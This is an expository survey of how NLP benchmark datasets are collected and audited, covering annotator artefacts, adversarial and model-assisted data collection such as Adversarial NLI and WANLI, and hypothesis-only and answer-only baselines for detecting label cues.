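Expert feedback produced the hardest questions and the ones least guessable from the passage and options. Crowd feedback cost more and worked less well, probably because the crowdworkers' grades were unreliable. Their agreement was 0.33, compared with 0.65 for experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The $3.76 excludes the experts' time, which would bring the cost to about $4.23. Once workers are trained, each further question costs $1.75, so the average cost per question falls as the dataset grows.

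Written explanations did not make the questions harder. Nangia and colleagues read 100 of them and found that about 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of these were trivial, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question." They leave open whether explanations would help if designers excluded workers who submit such text. Accuracy without the question was also lower in the group that wrote explanations, so part of the drop under expert feedback may have other causes.

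Only a fifth of the workers who completed the tutorial reached the final round, and they may have been better writers from the start, so the trial cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of selection. Strict selection also conflicts with the aim of spreading the writing over many people, which is why Nangia and colleagues kept their pool larger.

Harder questions were not always more varied. In samples of 200 questions, 15% of those from the expert group were stock questions that would fit any passage, such as "Which of the following is true?", compared with 3% from the group given only instructions. The questions in two existing datasets, CosmosQA and QuAIL, were harder than those from any of the four procedures. The designers of both datasets had steered workers towards particular kinds of reasoning, such as about time or causes. This may be a reason to prescribe question types,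 but those datasets also used different kinds of passage.

### Writing freely, editing text and using given words

Asking people to edit a sentence instead of writing one might save typing and keep the hypotheses for different labels similar. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared this with other ways of collecting NLI data. Nineteen professional annotators, about ten per procedure, produced 8,500 training pairs under each of five procedures:

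- writing hypotheses freely from a sentence, as for MultiNLI
- writing them from a whole paragraph
- editing a copy of the premise
- editing a different sentence that resembled the premise
- writing one sentence that was true only of the premise and one that was false only of it, with a similar second sentence for contrast

The researchers measured artefacts with a hypothesis-only classifier. To test whether training on the NLI data helps a model with other tasks, they also fine-tuned two pretrained models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on each dataset and then on the eight tasks of SuperGLUE, a language understanding benchmark.

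| Procedure | Accuracy without the premise (%) | SuperGLUE score, RoBERTa | SuperGLUE score, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No NLI training | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Writing from a sentence | 57.9 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Writing from a paragraph | 48.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Editing the premise | 40.4 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Editing a similar sentence | 45.1 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrasting two sentences | 56.9 (two labels) | 69.2 | 66.3 |

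Editing the premise nearly removed the hypothesis-only classifier's advantage over guessing, which would be right about a third of the time. It also largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, and no new strong cue appeared. Contrasting two sentences produced no neutral pairs, so it has to be compared with other two-label data. A classifier trained on a two-label sample of MultiNLI of the same size reached 62.4%.

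As training data, however, the free-writing dataset gave both models their best average score, though training on any of the five datasets was better than no NLI training. Much of RoBERTa's difference comes from one task, the Winograd Schema Challenge, where it scored 76.9% after free writing and between 65.4% and 68.3% after the four new procedures. With XLNet, three of the four new procedures came within a point of free writing. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the new procedures didn't help than that they did harm.

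Editing did not save time either, since every procedure took three to four minutes per prompt. Bowman and colleagues suggest that the new procedures may suit test data, while for training data, the creativity that free writing allows may justify accepting some artefacts.

A stricter option is to tell workers which words to use. Han, Kim and Oh (2020), in *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, had 15 workers write hypotheses for 15 SNLI premises in the usual way. They then looked for words these workers had rarely used with a given label, and asked 15 new workers to include such a word in each hypothesis with that label. A third group of 15 could choose one of five such words.

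A hypothesis-only classifier beat chance by 18.9 points on sentences written freely and by 9.7 points on those with a required word. But requiring a word raised the average time to write 45 sentences from about 24 minutes to 53, and four workers said the task sometimes felt impossible. Entailed sentences were especially difficult. Workers who could choose from five words took about 39 minutes, and the classifier's advantage was 11.1 points, not significantly different from that with one word. The significance tests compared 100 runs of the classifier per condition, so they do not measure how much the results would vary with other workers.

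### Monitoring while collection is under way

If designers review the data only after collection ends, they can no longer change the instructions. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) collected NLI pairs in five weekly rounds to test whether corrections between rounds would help. One group of annotators worked without intervention. For the second group, linguists reviewed the data every week and changed the task. The third group had the same changes and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

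From the second week on, the linguists banned words that had become too closely tied to a label. They also offered small bonuses for optional challenges, such as using no content word from the premise or referring to two different times. The second challenge addresses a gap that Bowman noticed in SNLI.

A hypothesis-only classifier did worse on the data from both monitored groups than on the unmonitored data, and the difference grew over the five rounds. A model trained on MultiNLI was also less accurate on the monitored data. By the end, it correctly labelled 87% of the unmonitored pairs, 82% of those written with the linguists' constraints and 84% of those from the group with the chatroom.

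Training on the monitored data did not clearly improve performance on two other NLI test sets, and the chatroom had no measurable effect. Assuming the linguists' time is worth $40 an hour, monitoring raised the cost per pair by 31%, or by 59% with the chatroom.

The challenges were voluntary, and workers attempted them in only 28.6% of examples without the chatroom and 21.2% with it. They tended to avoid the more abstract ones, such as drawing on background knowledge. Over half said in a survey that they would have done more for higher pay. Parrish and colleagues recommend a bonus of at least 15% of base pay.

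### A collection procedure

The following procedure combines these results. No study has tested it as a whole.

1. Rotate varied examples. Write examples with different openings and kinds of reasoning, show each annotator a random selection, and add good new items to the pool as collection proceeds. The students' responses in Parmar's study suggest that examples shape what people write, but rotating them is only a reasonable inference from that.

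2. Train writers and have experts grade their first items. Nangia's randomised trial supports the combination of training, feedback and selection, at least for multiple-choice questions. Graders should also mark down stock questions, since these became more common in the expert group.

3. Cap the number of items per worker. With a limit of 200, a dataset of 10,000 items needs at least 50 writers, and none can contribute more than 2%. In Nangia's trial, each writer who reached the final round with expert feedback had earned about $120 during training, which would add at least $0.60 per item here. The losses on unseen workers that Geva found make a cap sensible, but no trial has compared different limits.

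4. Assign rare phenomena explicitly. Before collection starts, list the cases the dataset must contain, such as negations that change the answer, and give each one a quota. The low take-up of Parrish's optional challenges suggests making these assignments part of the paid task. Quotas will secure coverage if workers can follow them, but the trials do not show that models trained on such data do better elsewhere.

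5. Count opening phrases each day. Sort the first two or three words of new items by frequency, both overall and for each label and worker, and compare them with the examples in the instructions. This is cheap and would have exposed DROP's "How many" questions early, though no study has tested daily counts on their own. Parrish's weekly checks, which included a hypothesis-only classifier, have experimental support. After every new rule, look for a substitute cue, as "only" became in Hu's data.

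6. Hold out whole annotators for the test set. Choose them before collection starts and keep everything they write out of the training data. Geva and colleagues recommend this on the strength of their results for unseen workers. It makes the score more honest without making the data more varied. It is also reasonable to give the held-out annotators different instruction examples, so that they do not copy the same patterns as everyone else.

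## Using models while the examples are written

A language model can help write a dataset in two ways. Writers can try to produce examples that the model labels incorrectly, seeing its label at once and earning a bonus when it is wrong. The model can also write examples itself, which people then label or correct. Both methods are meant to avoid the few patterns that crowdworkers fall back on, but both can leave new patterns in the data.

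### The loop behind Adversarial NLI

In adversarial collection, people write examples that a given model gets wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Adversarial NLI* to build an NLI dataset over three rounds, each with four steps.

1. Write. A crowdworker saw a passage as the premise and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect". The worker then wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model might mislabel.

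2. Check the model's answer. The worker saw the probability that the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the later ones. If it was wrong, the worker explained what might have misled it.

3. Verify. Two other people labelled each hypothesis that had fooled the model. If they did not both agree with the writer, a third person broke the tie, and the researchers discarded examples on which the writer and the verifiers still disagreed.

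4. Retrain. The researchers trained a new model on the new examples and on existing NLI data. This model was the opponent in the next round.

Without the third step, a worker could earn the bonus with a hypothesis whose label was simply wrong.

In the first round, the writers tried to fool a BERT model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third rounds, the researchers used several RoBERTa models and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the weaknesses of a single model. The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds. The third round added news, fiction, how-to articles and transcripts of trials and debates.

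| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Share of examples that were verified model errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries per premise | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Median time per verified error | 125 seconds | 189 seconds | 157 seconds |

It became harder to write examples that the models got wrong. Errors rose slightly in the third round, which introduced new kinds of text, but on Wikipedia passages alone the error rate fell to 6.9%.

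The test sets contain only verified errors, while the training sets also include attempts that the model labelled correctly, which nobody verified. Nie and colleagues assigned part of the test data to annotators who wrote none of the training data.

### What an opponent improves

A worker who inserts "not" to make a contradiction earns no bonus if the model they are trying to fool has learned that cue from SNLI. Familiar cues should therefore become rarer. To test this, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without the premise. The table shows its accuracy in per cent. Guessing would be right about a third of the time.

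| Test set | Premise and hypothesis, all training data | Hypothesis only, all training data | Hypothesis only, SNLI and MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 73.8 | 49.7 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 48.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 44.4 | 42.8 | 32.2 |
| SNLI | 92.6 | 71.4 | 71.8 |
| MultiNLI (same genres as in training) | 91.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |

A hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did no better than guessing on the new test sets, so the cues from those two datasets were useless there. But one also trained on Adversarial NLI scored between 42.8% and 49.7%, so the new hypotheses have cues of their own. In the last two rounds, seeing the premise added less than three points. Nie and colleagues conclude that these test sets are too hard for the models of the time. The small gain also means that a score somewhat above chance on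 these test sets is weak evidence that a model compares the premise and hypothesis.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited 14 datasets by testing how well six surface features, such as length and negation, predict the answers. Adversarial NLI was among the four datasets with the least leakage, while the older SNLI and MultiNLI had more.

The new examples were also useful for training. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same number of adversarial examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on development items from the first round rose from 45.1% to 72.6%. Its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI hardly changed.

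Annotators' personal habits seem to explain a little of the gain from training on Adversarial NLI. Before training, RoBERTa scored 31.1% on the whole test set and 31.4% on items by annotators whose work was kept out of the training data. After training, it scored 53.7% and 49.7% respectively. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but about four points may come from familiarity with particular writers.

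Another argument for the method is that researchers can collect a new round whenever models solve the old one. Nie and colleagues concede that ordinary collection is probably cheaper because it does not strictly need verification, although they still recommend it.

### Whether adversarial examples make better training data

Adversarial NLI had no comparison group writing about the same passages without a model to fool. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) included such a group in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or questions without a model.

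All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and each worker wrote five questions per passage and highlighted the answers. Workers received a base pay of $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then built three training sets for each opponent, with the same number of questions per passage. One contained only questions that had fooled the model, another contained a random sample of all the adversarial group's questions, and the third contained questions written without a model. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each of the three sets for BERT, which had about 11,300 questions each.

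| Test set | Questions that fooled BERT (%) | Any adversarial questions (%) | Ordinary questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions written to fool RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Adversarial training data helped with other adversarial questions, but usually not elsewhere. On 11 of 12 datasets from other sources, RoBERTa did better after training on ordinary questions than on those that had fooled BERT. The exception was DROP, whose questions had also been written with a model as the opponent. BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions on nine of the 12 datasets, by more than ten points on six of those.

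Training on only the questions that had fooled the model usually gave worse results than training on random samples of all the adversarial questions, so a dataset builder should keep the failed attempts. Nie and colleagues had found the opposite with their data, where verified errors were more useful for training than unverified examples. Adding the adversarial questions to an existing dataset of 23,100 questions narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary questions on several tests.

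The workers' choice of questions may explain these results. Among 1,130 development questions written without a model, 220 were "who" questions and 148 were "when" questions. Among 1,130 that fooled BERT, 159 were "who" questions and only 50 were "when" questions. BERT was probably good at finding people and dates, which gave workers a reason to ask about something else. Writing questions against a model removes one kind of repetition from the data, but a model trained only on the successful questions then has few examples of some of the most ordinary ones.

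Kaushik and colleagues used a single round with a fixed model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether more rounds would close such gaps. The researchers limited the task to ten paragraphs so that the model would improve quickly, and ran 20 rounds of about a day each. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, a second wrote them against the same model throughout, and a third wrote them against a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses, of which about 7,000 remained after other workers checked the labels.

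For the test, three of the researchers and five invited specialists wrote 1,000 examples about the same paragraphs without a model, and 979 remained after a check. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy after the first four rounds, but its benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, models trained on data from the updated opponent made 26% fewer errors than those trained on ordinary data. The updated opponent also gave significantly better results than the fixed one. The examples collected with it had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure, and fewer artefacts, than those written without a model.

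These results do not contradict Kaushik's, since both studies found that ordinary data was better at first. A plausible explanation is that writers concentrate on whatever the current model gets wrong, and need to work against many models before they have covered the task. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that writers will converge on the kinds of reasoning the current model handles badly, and that the next model will handle them better after retraining. In Nie's samples, the share of items involving numbers fell from 38% in the first round to 10% in the third, which fits this explanation.

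However, Wallace and colleagues tested the models only on the ten paragraphs the workers had written about. They hope the advantage would carry over to a dataset with many more premises, but that would require many more examples per round. A designer who can run only one or two rounds is working in conditions closer to those of Kaushik's study.

### What an adversarial test measures

A set that contains only a model's mistakes is bound to be hard for that model. In the second round of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa was the opponent and scored 19.3% on the resulting test set, well below chance. A BERT model that was also not trained on data from that round scored 32.6%, although BERT is weaker than RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI. Anyone who compared the two models on this test set alone would wrongly conclude that BERT is stronger.

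Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same effect with newer models. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa did clearly better. RoBERTa, the model the writers had tried to fool, scored markedly below chance, so the test sets were harder for all the models but hardest for RoBERTa. The researchers warn that too few datasets had been collected adversarially, and against too few different models, for a firm conclusion.

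Most of Phang and colleagues' evidence comes from adversarial filtering, in which researchers use a model to remove easy items from an existing dataset. Filtering costs much less than paying writers, so the team could repeat it with 18 models on four datasets. They found three problems.

- A model nearly always lost several places in the ranking when the researchers had used the same pretrained model as the filter. None gained a place this way.
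- The ranking of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With scores so close together, a few items can change the order.
- The stronger the filter, the more often the remaining SNLI and MultiNLI items were ones on which annotators had disagreed. Some may be mislabelled or have no single right answer.

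The third problem should be less severe in adversarial collection if other people verify every item, as they did for the test sets of Adversarial NLI.

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) object to such tests on principle. They argue that a benchmark should cover the full range of language that a task involves, and that collecting a model's failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this. Collecting failures can remove skills that the task requires but the opponent already has, so a new model that lacks one of those skills would score no lower for it.

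The selection can also make one model score higher than another just because its errors are different. Suppose models A and B each get 100 of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, but only ten of those questions are the same. On a test made up of the 100 questions A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, because the test leaves out the other 90 questions B got wrong.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, but the results for RoBERTa and BERT on Adversarial NLI fit it. Bowman and Dahl still see a use for adversarial methods. They suggest competitions in which people try to fool each of several systems, and each system is scored by how hard it is to fool. The share of verified errors and the number of tries in Nie's study are such measures. They are fairer than a fixed test set because every model faces attempts aimed at it.

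### Letting a model extend hard examples

Another approach is to have a model write the examples and people judge them. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) did this in *WANLI* because crowdworkers generally write correct examples but tend to repeat themselves. Their method started from MultiNLI and had four stages.

First, they looked for examples that were ambiguous for RoBERTa, meaning that its confidence in the correct label varied widely during training. Ambiguous examples are less likely to contain common cues, since a model quickly learns to label those that do. They took each example from the most ambiguous quarter of the data and added the four most similar ones with the same label. They measured similarity using RoBERTa's internal representation of each pair, which tended to group examples by the kind of reasoning rather than by topic.

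Second, they gave each group of five to GPT-3, a language model that can continue a pattern from a few examples, and had it write five new pairs. One group included a MultiNLI pair about a 5% chance of being free of defects and a 95% chance of having one. GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied" from this group.

Third, the researchers removed copies and malformed text, and then kept the half of the new pairs that RoBERTa was least certain about. Because these pairs had no confirmed label, they could not measure confidence in the correct one. They used this formula instead:

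variability(x) = the maximum over labels y of SD[p₁(y|x), p₂(y|x), …, p_E(y|x)]

Here p₁(y|x) is the probability that RoBERTa gives to label y for pair x after the first pass through its training data, E is the number of passes, and SD is the standard deviation. If one pair's probability of entailment is 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 after three passes, the standard deviation is about 0.24. If another pair's is 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, the standard deviation is about 0.02. The first pair would be much more likely to stay in the dataset.

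Finally, two crowdworkers reviewed each pair. They chose the label themselves and could revise the text or discard the pair. Of 118,724 reviewed pairs, 107,885 remained, and only 3.54% of these contain a revision. Liu and colleagues asked for minimal changes because workers who rewrite freely may return to their old habits.

RoBERTa did better on eight outside test sets when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI, which is about four times as large. The gains included 11% on HANS, a test for shortcuts such as relying on shared words, and 9% on Adversarial NLI. Liu and colleagues also report that WANLI contains fewer of the previously documented artefacts than MultiNLI.

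The researchers measured these gains on the same kind of model they had used to choose the examples, so another model might benefit less. Choosing uncertain examples may also have made labelling harder. On pairs that neither worker revised, the two workers' agreement was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. When they chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. That may be acceptable in training data, but in a test it would count some reasonable answers as errors. WANLI's test set is also a random sample of the same data, so it shares any patterns that GPT-3 introduced.

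### Letting a model write the whole dataset

Building WANLI involved choosing source examples, filtering the generated output and having people label it. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested what happens without these steps. They gave language models the instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. They dropped one model because too many of its labels were wrong, and kept the output of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral. Each of these three datasets had 133,629 training pairs.

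They then trained hypothesis-only classifiers based on BERT and tested each one on all the datasets. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier trained on | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The labels of the model-written hypotheses could be guessed with 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the crowdworkers' hypotheses. The cues also carried over between models. A classifier trained on Llama-2's hypotheses labelled 81% of GPT-4's correctly, so using several models to write the hypotheses would not necessarily remove the artefacts.

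The classifier trained on SNLI was even more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses (88%) than on SNLI's own (72%). GPT-4 apparently makes many of the same choices as crowdworkers, but more consistently. All three models used general words such as "person" or "outdoors" for entailment, added purposes or feelings for neutral pairs, and described an incompatible activity for contradictions. GPT-4 wrote one contradiction for each of about 44,500 premises, and more than a fifth of these contradictions (over 10,000) contain the phrase "swimming in a pool".

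Some of the cues came from the instructions. In Mistral's data, for example, "sitting" and "couch" were signs of a contradiction, and both words are in the sample caption about pets on a couch. Human writers also copy from their instructions, but here one model with one set of instructions produced the whole dataset.

Checking the labels would not have revealed any of this. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of the labels in a sample of GPT-4's pairs, slightly more than in SNLI (92.7%). The study used 2023 models with one prompt and one set of sampling settings, so newer models or more varied prompts may do better. Its findings apply to unfiltered output, not to every use of a language model to write examples.

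### When only one label comes from a machine

Designers also use language models to write only the wrong answers for a test. HaluEval is a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its question-answering part pairs correct answers with machine-written wrong ones. According to Namjoo and colleagues, the wrong answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would therefore do very well without using any facts about the subject.

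Their classifier, which uses only the six surface features, reached an AUC of 0.973 on this dataset. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Janiak and colleagues had already documented the length difference in 2025.

Reusing the data spreads the problem to other benchmarks. HaluBench, another hallucination benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval without changing the text or labels. The surface classifier scored 0.971 on those items.

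Making the answers similar in length would help, but not always enough. MedHallu pairs the conclusions of medical studies with wrong answers written by a model. The classifier's AUC was 0.821 with all six features and 0.710 with word count alone, so the two kinds of answer differ in more than length. When a person or a source document supplies one side and a model the other, any difference in style becomes a cue. Having the same model write both sides would remove this cue, but the model might still write true and false statements differently, as crowdworkers did with fitting and unfitting story endings.

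A similar problem arises in fact-checking data when software assembles the evidence for one of the labels. The labels in these datasets show whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. To create insufficient evidence, designers may insert a fixed placeholder, attach an unrelated passage, or use a search program to find a passage that resembles the claim but does not settle it. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) tested whether models trained on one kind of insufficient evidence would recognise another. They used scientific claims and changed only how the insufficient evidence was made.

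A model trained on placeholders achieved a perfect F1 score on the "insufficient evidence" label when the test also used placeholders, and a score of zero when the evidence was relevant but incomplete. It recognised none of the 54 difficult items that people had confirmed as insufficient, and gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3%. The model had learned to detect the placeholder and otherwise treated related text as supporting or refuting the claim.

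Qiu and colleagues deliberately chose placeholders as an extreme case. A model trained on unrelated passages did not do much better, recognising 21.6% of the difficult items. Training on passages that resembled the claim raised this to 69.1%. Mixing several kinds of insufficient evidence also helped, but performance still depended on how the designers made the test items.

The more realistic items need human checks. Annotators examined 250 candidates that software had selected as related to the claim but insufficient to settle it, and rejected 10.8%, in some cases because the passage did settle the claim. Qiu and colleagues recommend reporting a separate score for each way of constructing the evidence, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

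### Which method suits training data and which suits test data

The best-supported way to write training data with a model is to have it write new examples based on difficult ones and have people label the results, as in WANLI. This method needs an existing dataset and a trained model to select the difficult examples. Where neither exists, designers can have a language model write from varied prompts, but they should train a hypothesis-only classifier on a first batch before paying for more.

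Asking annotators to write examples that fool a model is a good way to collect training data if the designer can retrain the model over many rounds. With only one or two rounds, it is safer to mix the adversarial examples with ordinary ones and to include the attempts that failed to fool the model. Wallace's and Liu's studies used different tests, so they do not show whether this method or having a model write the examples gives better training data for the same money.

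For test data, the main score should come from items that people wrote without an opponent model, with whole annotators held out as before. Adversarial items are useful as a second test because they reveal weaknesses the first one misses. The two scores should stay separate, because a combined average would depend on how many items of each kind the designer happened to collect. Developers should also name the opponent model and exclude it, along with other versions of the same pretrained model, from the ranking on the adversarial items. Phang and colleagues suggest that using several unrelated models as opponents might spread the disadvantage more evenly.

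Machine-written text is riskier in a test than in training data, because a cue in the test raises the score of every model that has learned it. If designers need a model to write wrong answers, they should also have it rewrite the correct ones, have people confirm both, and compare the two sets for length, negation and wording before release.

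## Testing whether the answer can be guessed from part of the input

Someone who has collected a first batch of examples, or who has only a published benchmark, can look for cues with a partial-input baseline. The test requires few resources, but the score depends on how researchers divide the data and which model they use, and it is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison.

### How to run the test

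Feng and colleagues describe the basic test in four steps: choose one part of the input, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model (the probe) on the shortened training examples, and score it on the shortened test examples. The procedure below adds precautions, most of them from other studies.

1. Choose what to hide. If people need several parts of the input to be sure of the answer, hide each in turn. When the probe is a language model answering a prompt, researchers can also overwrite the hidden text instead of deleting it. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replace every word piece of the question with a placeholder, so that the prompt keeps its usual form and only the content is missing.

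2. Keep related items together. All hypotheses about one premise, or all questions about one scene, belong on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe can profit from what it has learned about that premise or scene. If only a test set exists, divide it into five parts (folds), train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every item has a score from a probe that never trained on it. A second run that also keeps each annotator's items together would show how much the probe gains from personal habits.

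3. Score the same model before and after training. A pretrained model may be able to answer some items from general knowledge. The gain from training is a better guide to what the dataset itself teaches. A simple word-counting classifier knows nothing before training, so this comparison does not apply to it.

4. Compare the score with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. Calculate it on the same items. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on SciTail, a set of science statements, and it labelled 66.6% of both the development and the test items correctly. The most frequent label made up 50.4% of the development items and 60.0% of the test items, so the classifier's advantage was 16 points on one and 6.5 on the other.

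5. Report the uncertainty. This includes the standard error, the spread over several training runs, and the rule for scoring replies that are not valid answers.

### A worked example

A designer trains a hypothesis-only classifier and tests it on 1,000 items with three possible labels. The most frequent label accounts for 35% of the items, and the classifier gets 540 right, or 54%. The standard error of that score is

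√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.54 × 0.46/1000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 57%. The majority share would also vary a little from one sample to the next, but chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 19 points.

A smaller test might have missed a weaker cue. With 100 items, the standard error is about five points, so a score of 40% would be hard to tell from the baseline. The formula also treats the items as independent, but three hypotheses about the same premise are not quite independent, so the true error is probably somewhat larger. Resampling whole groups of related items gives a better estimate of the error.

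The 54% includes many items that the classifier would get right by guessing, so it doesn't measure the share of items that contain a cue. Suppose the classifier recognises the label with certainty in a share c of the items and matches the majority baseline of 35% on the rest. Then c + 0.35(1 − c) = 0.54, so c is about 0.29. Real cues are usually less certain and spread over more items, so 29% gives only a rough sense of scale.

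### NLI datasets without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that considers only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test examples correctly, compared with a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the test set with the same genres as the training data and 52.3% on the one with other genres, compared with a majority baseline of about 35% on both. The small difference suggests that most of the cues do not depend on the genre.

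Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets in the same year, using a neural network as the classifier. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses for two of them. For five others, people had mostly just judged pairs that software had put together. The remaining three were converted from data for other language tasks.

| Dataset | Origin | Approximate size | Accuracy without the premise (%) | Majority baseline (%) | Difference (points) |
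|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowdworkers | 550,000 | 69.0 | 34.3 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | Written by crowdworkers | 425,000 | 55.5 | 35.5 | 20.1 |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6 | 57.3 | 5.4 |
| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9 | 56.9 | 0 |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 0 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |
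| SPR | Converted | 150,000 | 86.6 | 65.4 | 21.1 |
| FN+ | Converted | 150,000 | 61.1 | 57.5 | 3.6 |
| DPR | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The classifier beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. SNLI had by far the largest gap, but Poliak and colleagues saw no general pattern linking the size of the gap to how a dataset was built, since SPR, which no crowdworker wrote for this purpose, had a slightly larger gap than MultiNLI.

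Some of the zeros may be due to a lack of training data. The four datasets without a gap are the four smallest, and on each of them the classifier gave every item the same label. SICK, one of the four, may contain a cue that the classifier had too little data to learn. According to Gururangan and colleagues, Lai and Hockenmaier reported in 2014 that negation, shared words and pairs such as "dog" and "animal" were highly predictive of SICK's labels. Counting shared words requires both sentences, but a negation can be visible in the hypothesis alone.

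The score also depends on the probe. On SNLI the difference is modest: fastText scored 67.0%, Poliak's network 69.0%, the BERT model that Feng and colleagues used 70.1%, and Nie's RoBERTa model 71.8%. On MultiNLI, fastText scored 53.9% and RoBERTa 62.0%, although Nie and colleagues also trained their model on SNLI. Reports of partial-input scores should therefore name the probe, and a low score from a weak probe should be checked with a stronger one.

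A high score on partial input does not show which words carry the signal. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) both point out that it also does not show that a model given the full input relies on those words.

### Multiple choice without the question

Many current benchmarks for language models consist of multiple-choice questions. Here the usual test hides the question and leaves only the answer options.

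Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested this without training a probe. They gave four language models between 5 and 25 solved examples in the prompt and asked them to pick the right answer from the options alone. The questions came from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a description continues). In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than the majority baseline. The largest gain was 33 points, when LLaMA-2 answered 58.5% of the HellaSwag items correctly. In HellaSwag, people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the two may differ in style.

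A prompted model can use only what it already knows and what it picks up from a few examples. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, instead trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training data if it had any. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test set and tested on the other half, so similar questions may have appeared in both halves.

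| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Trained on the options alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (image also hidden) | 10 | 51 |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 23% with prompting alone and 41% after training. Other researchers had selected GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag, partly because prompted models did worse on it without the question, but the trained model did better on it than on HellaSwag itself. Anyone who cleans a benchmark by removing items that a prompted model can guess should therefore check the result with a trained model.

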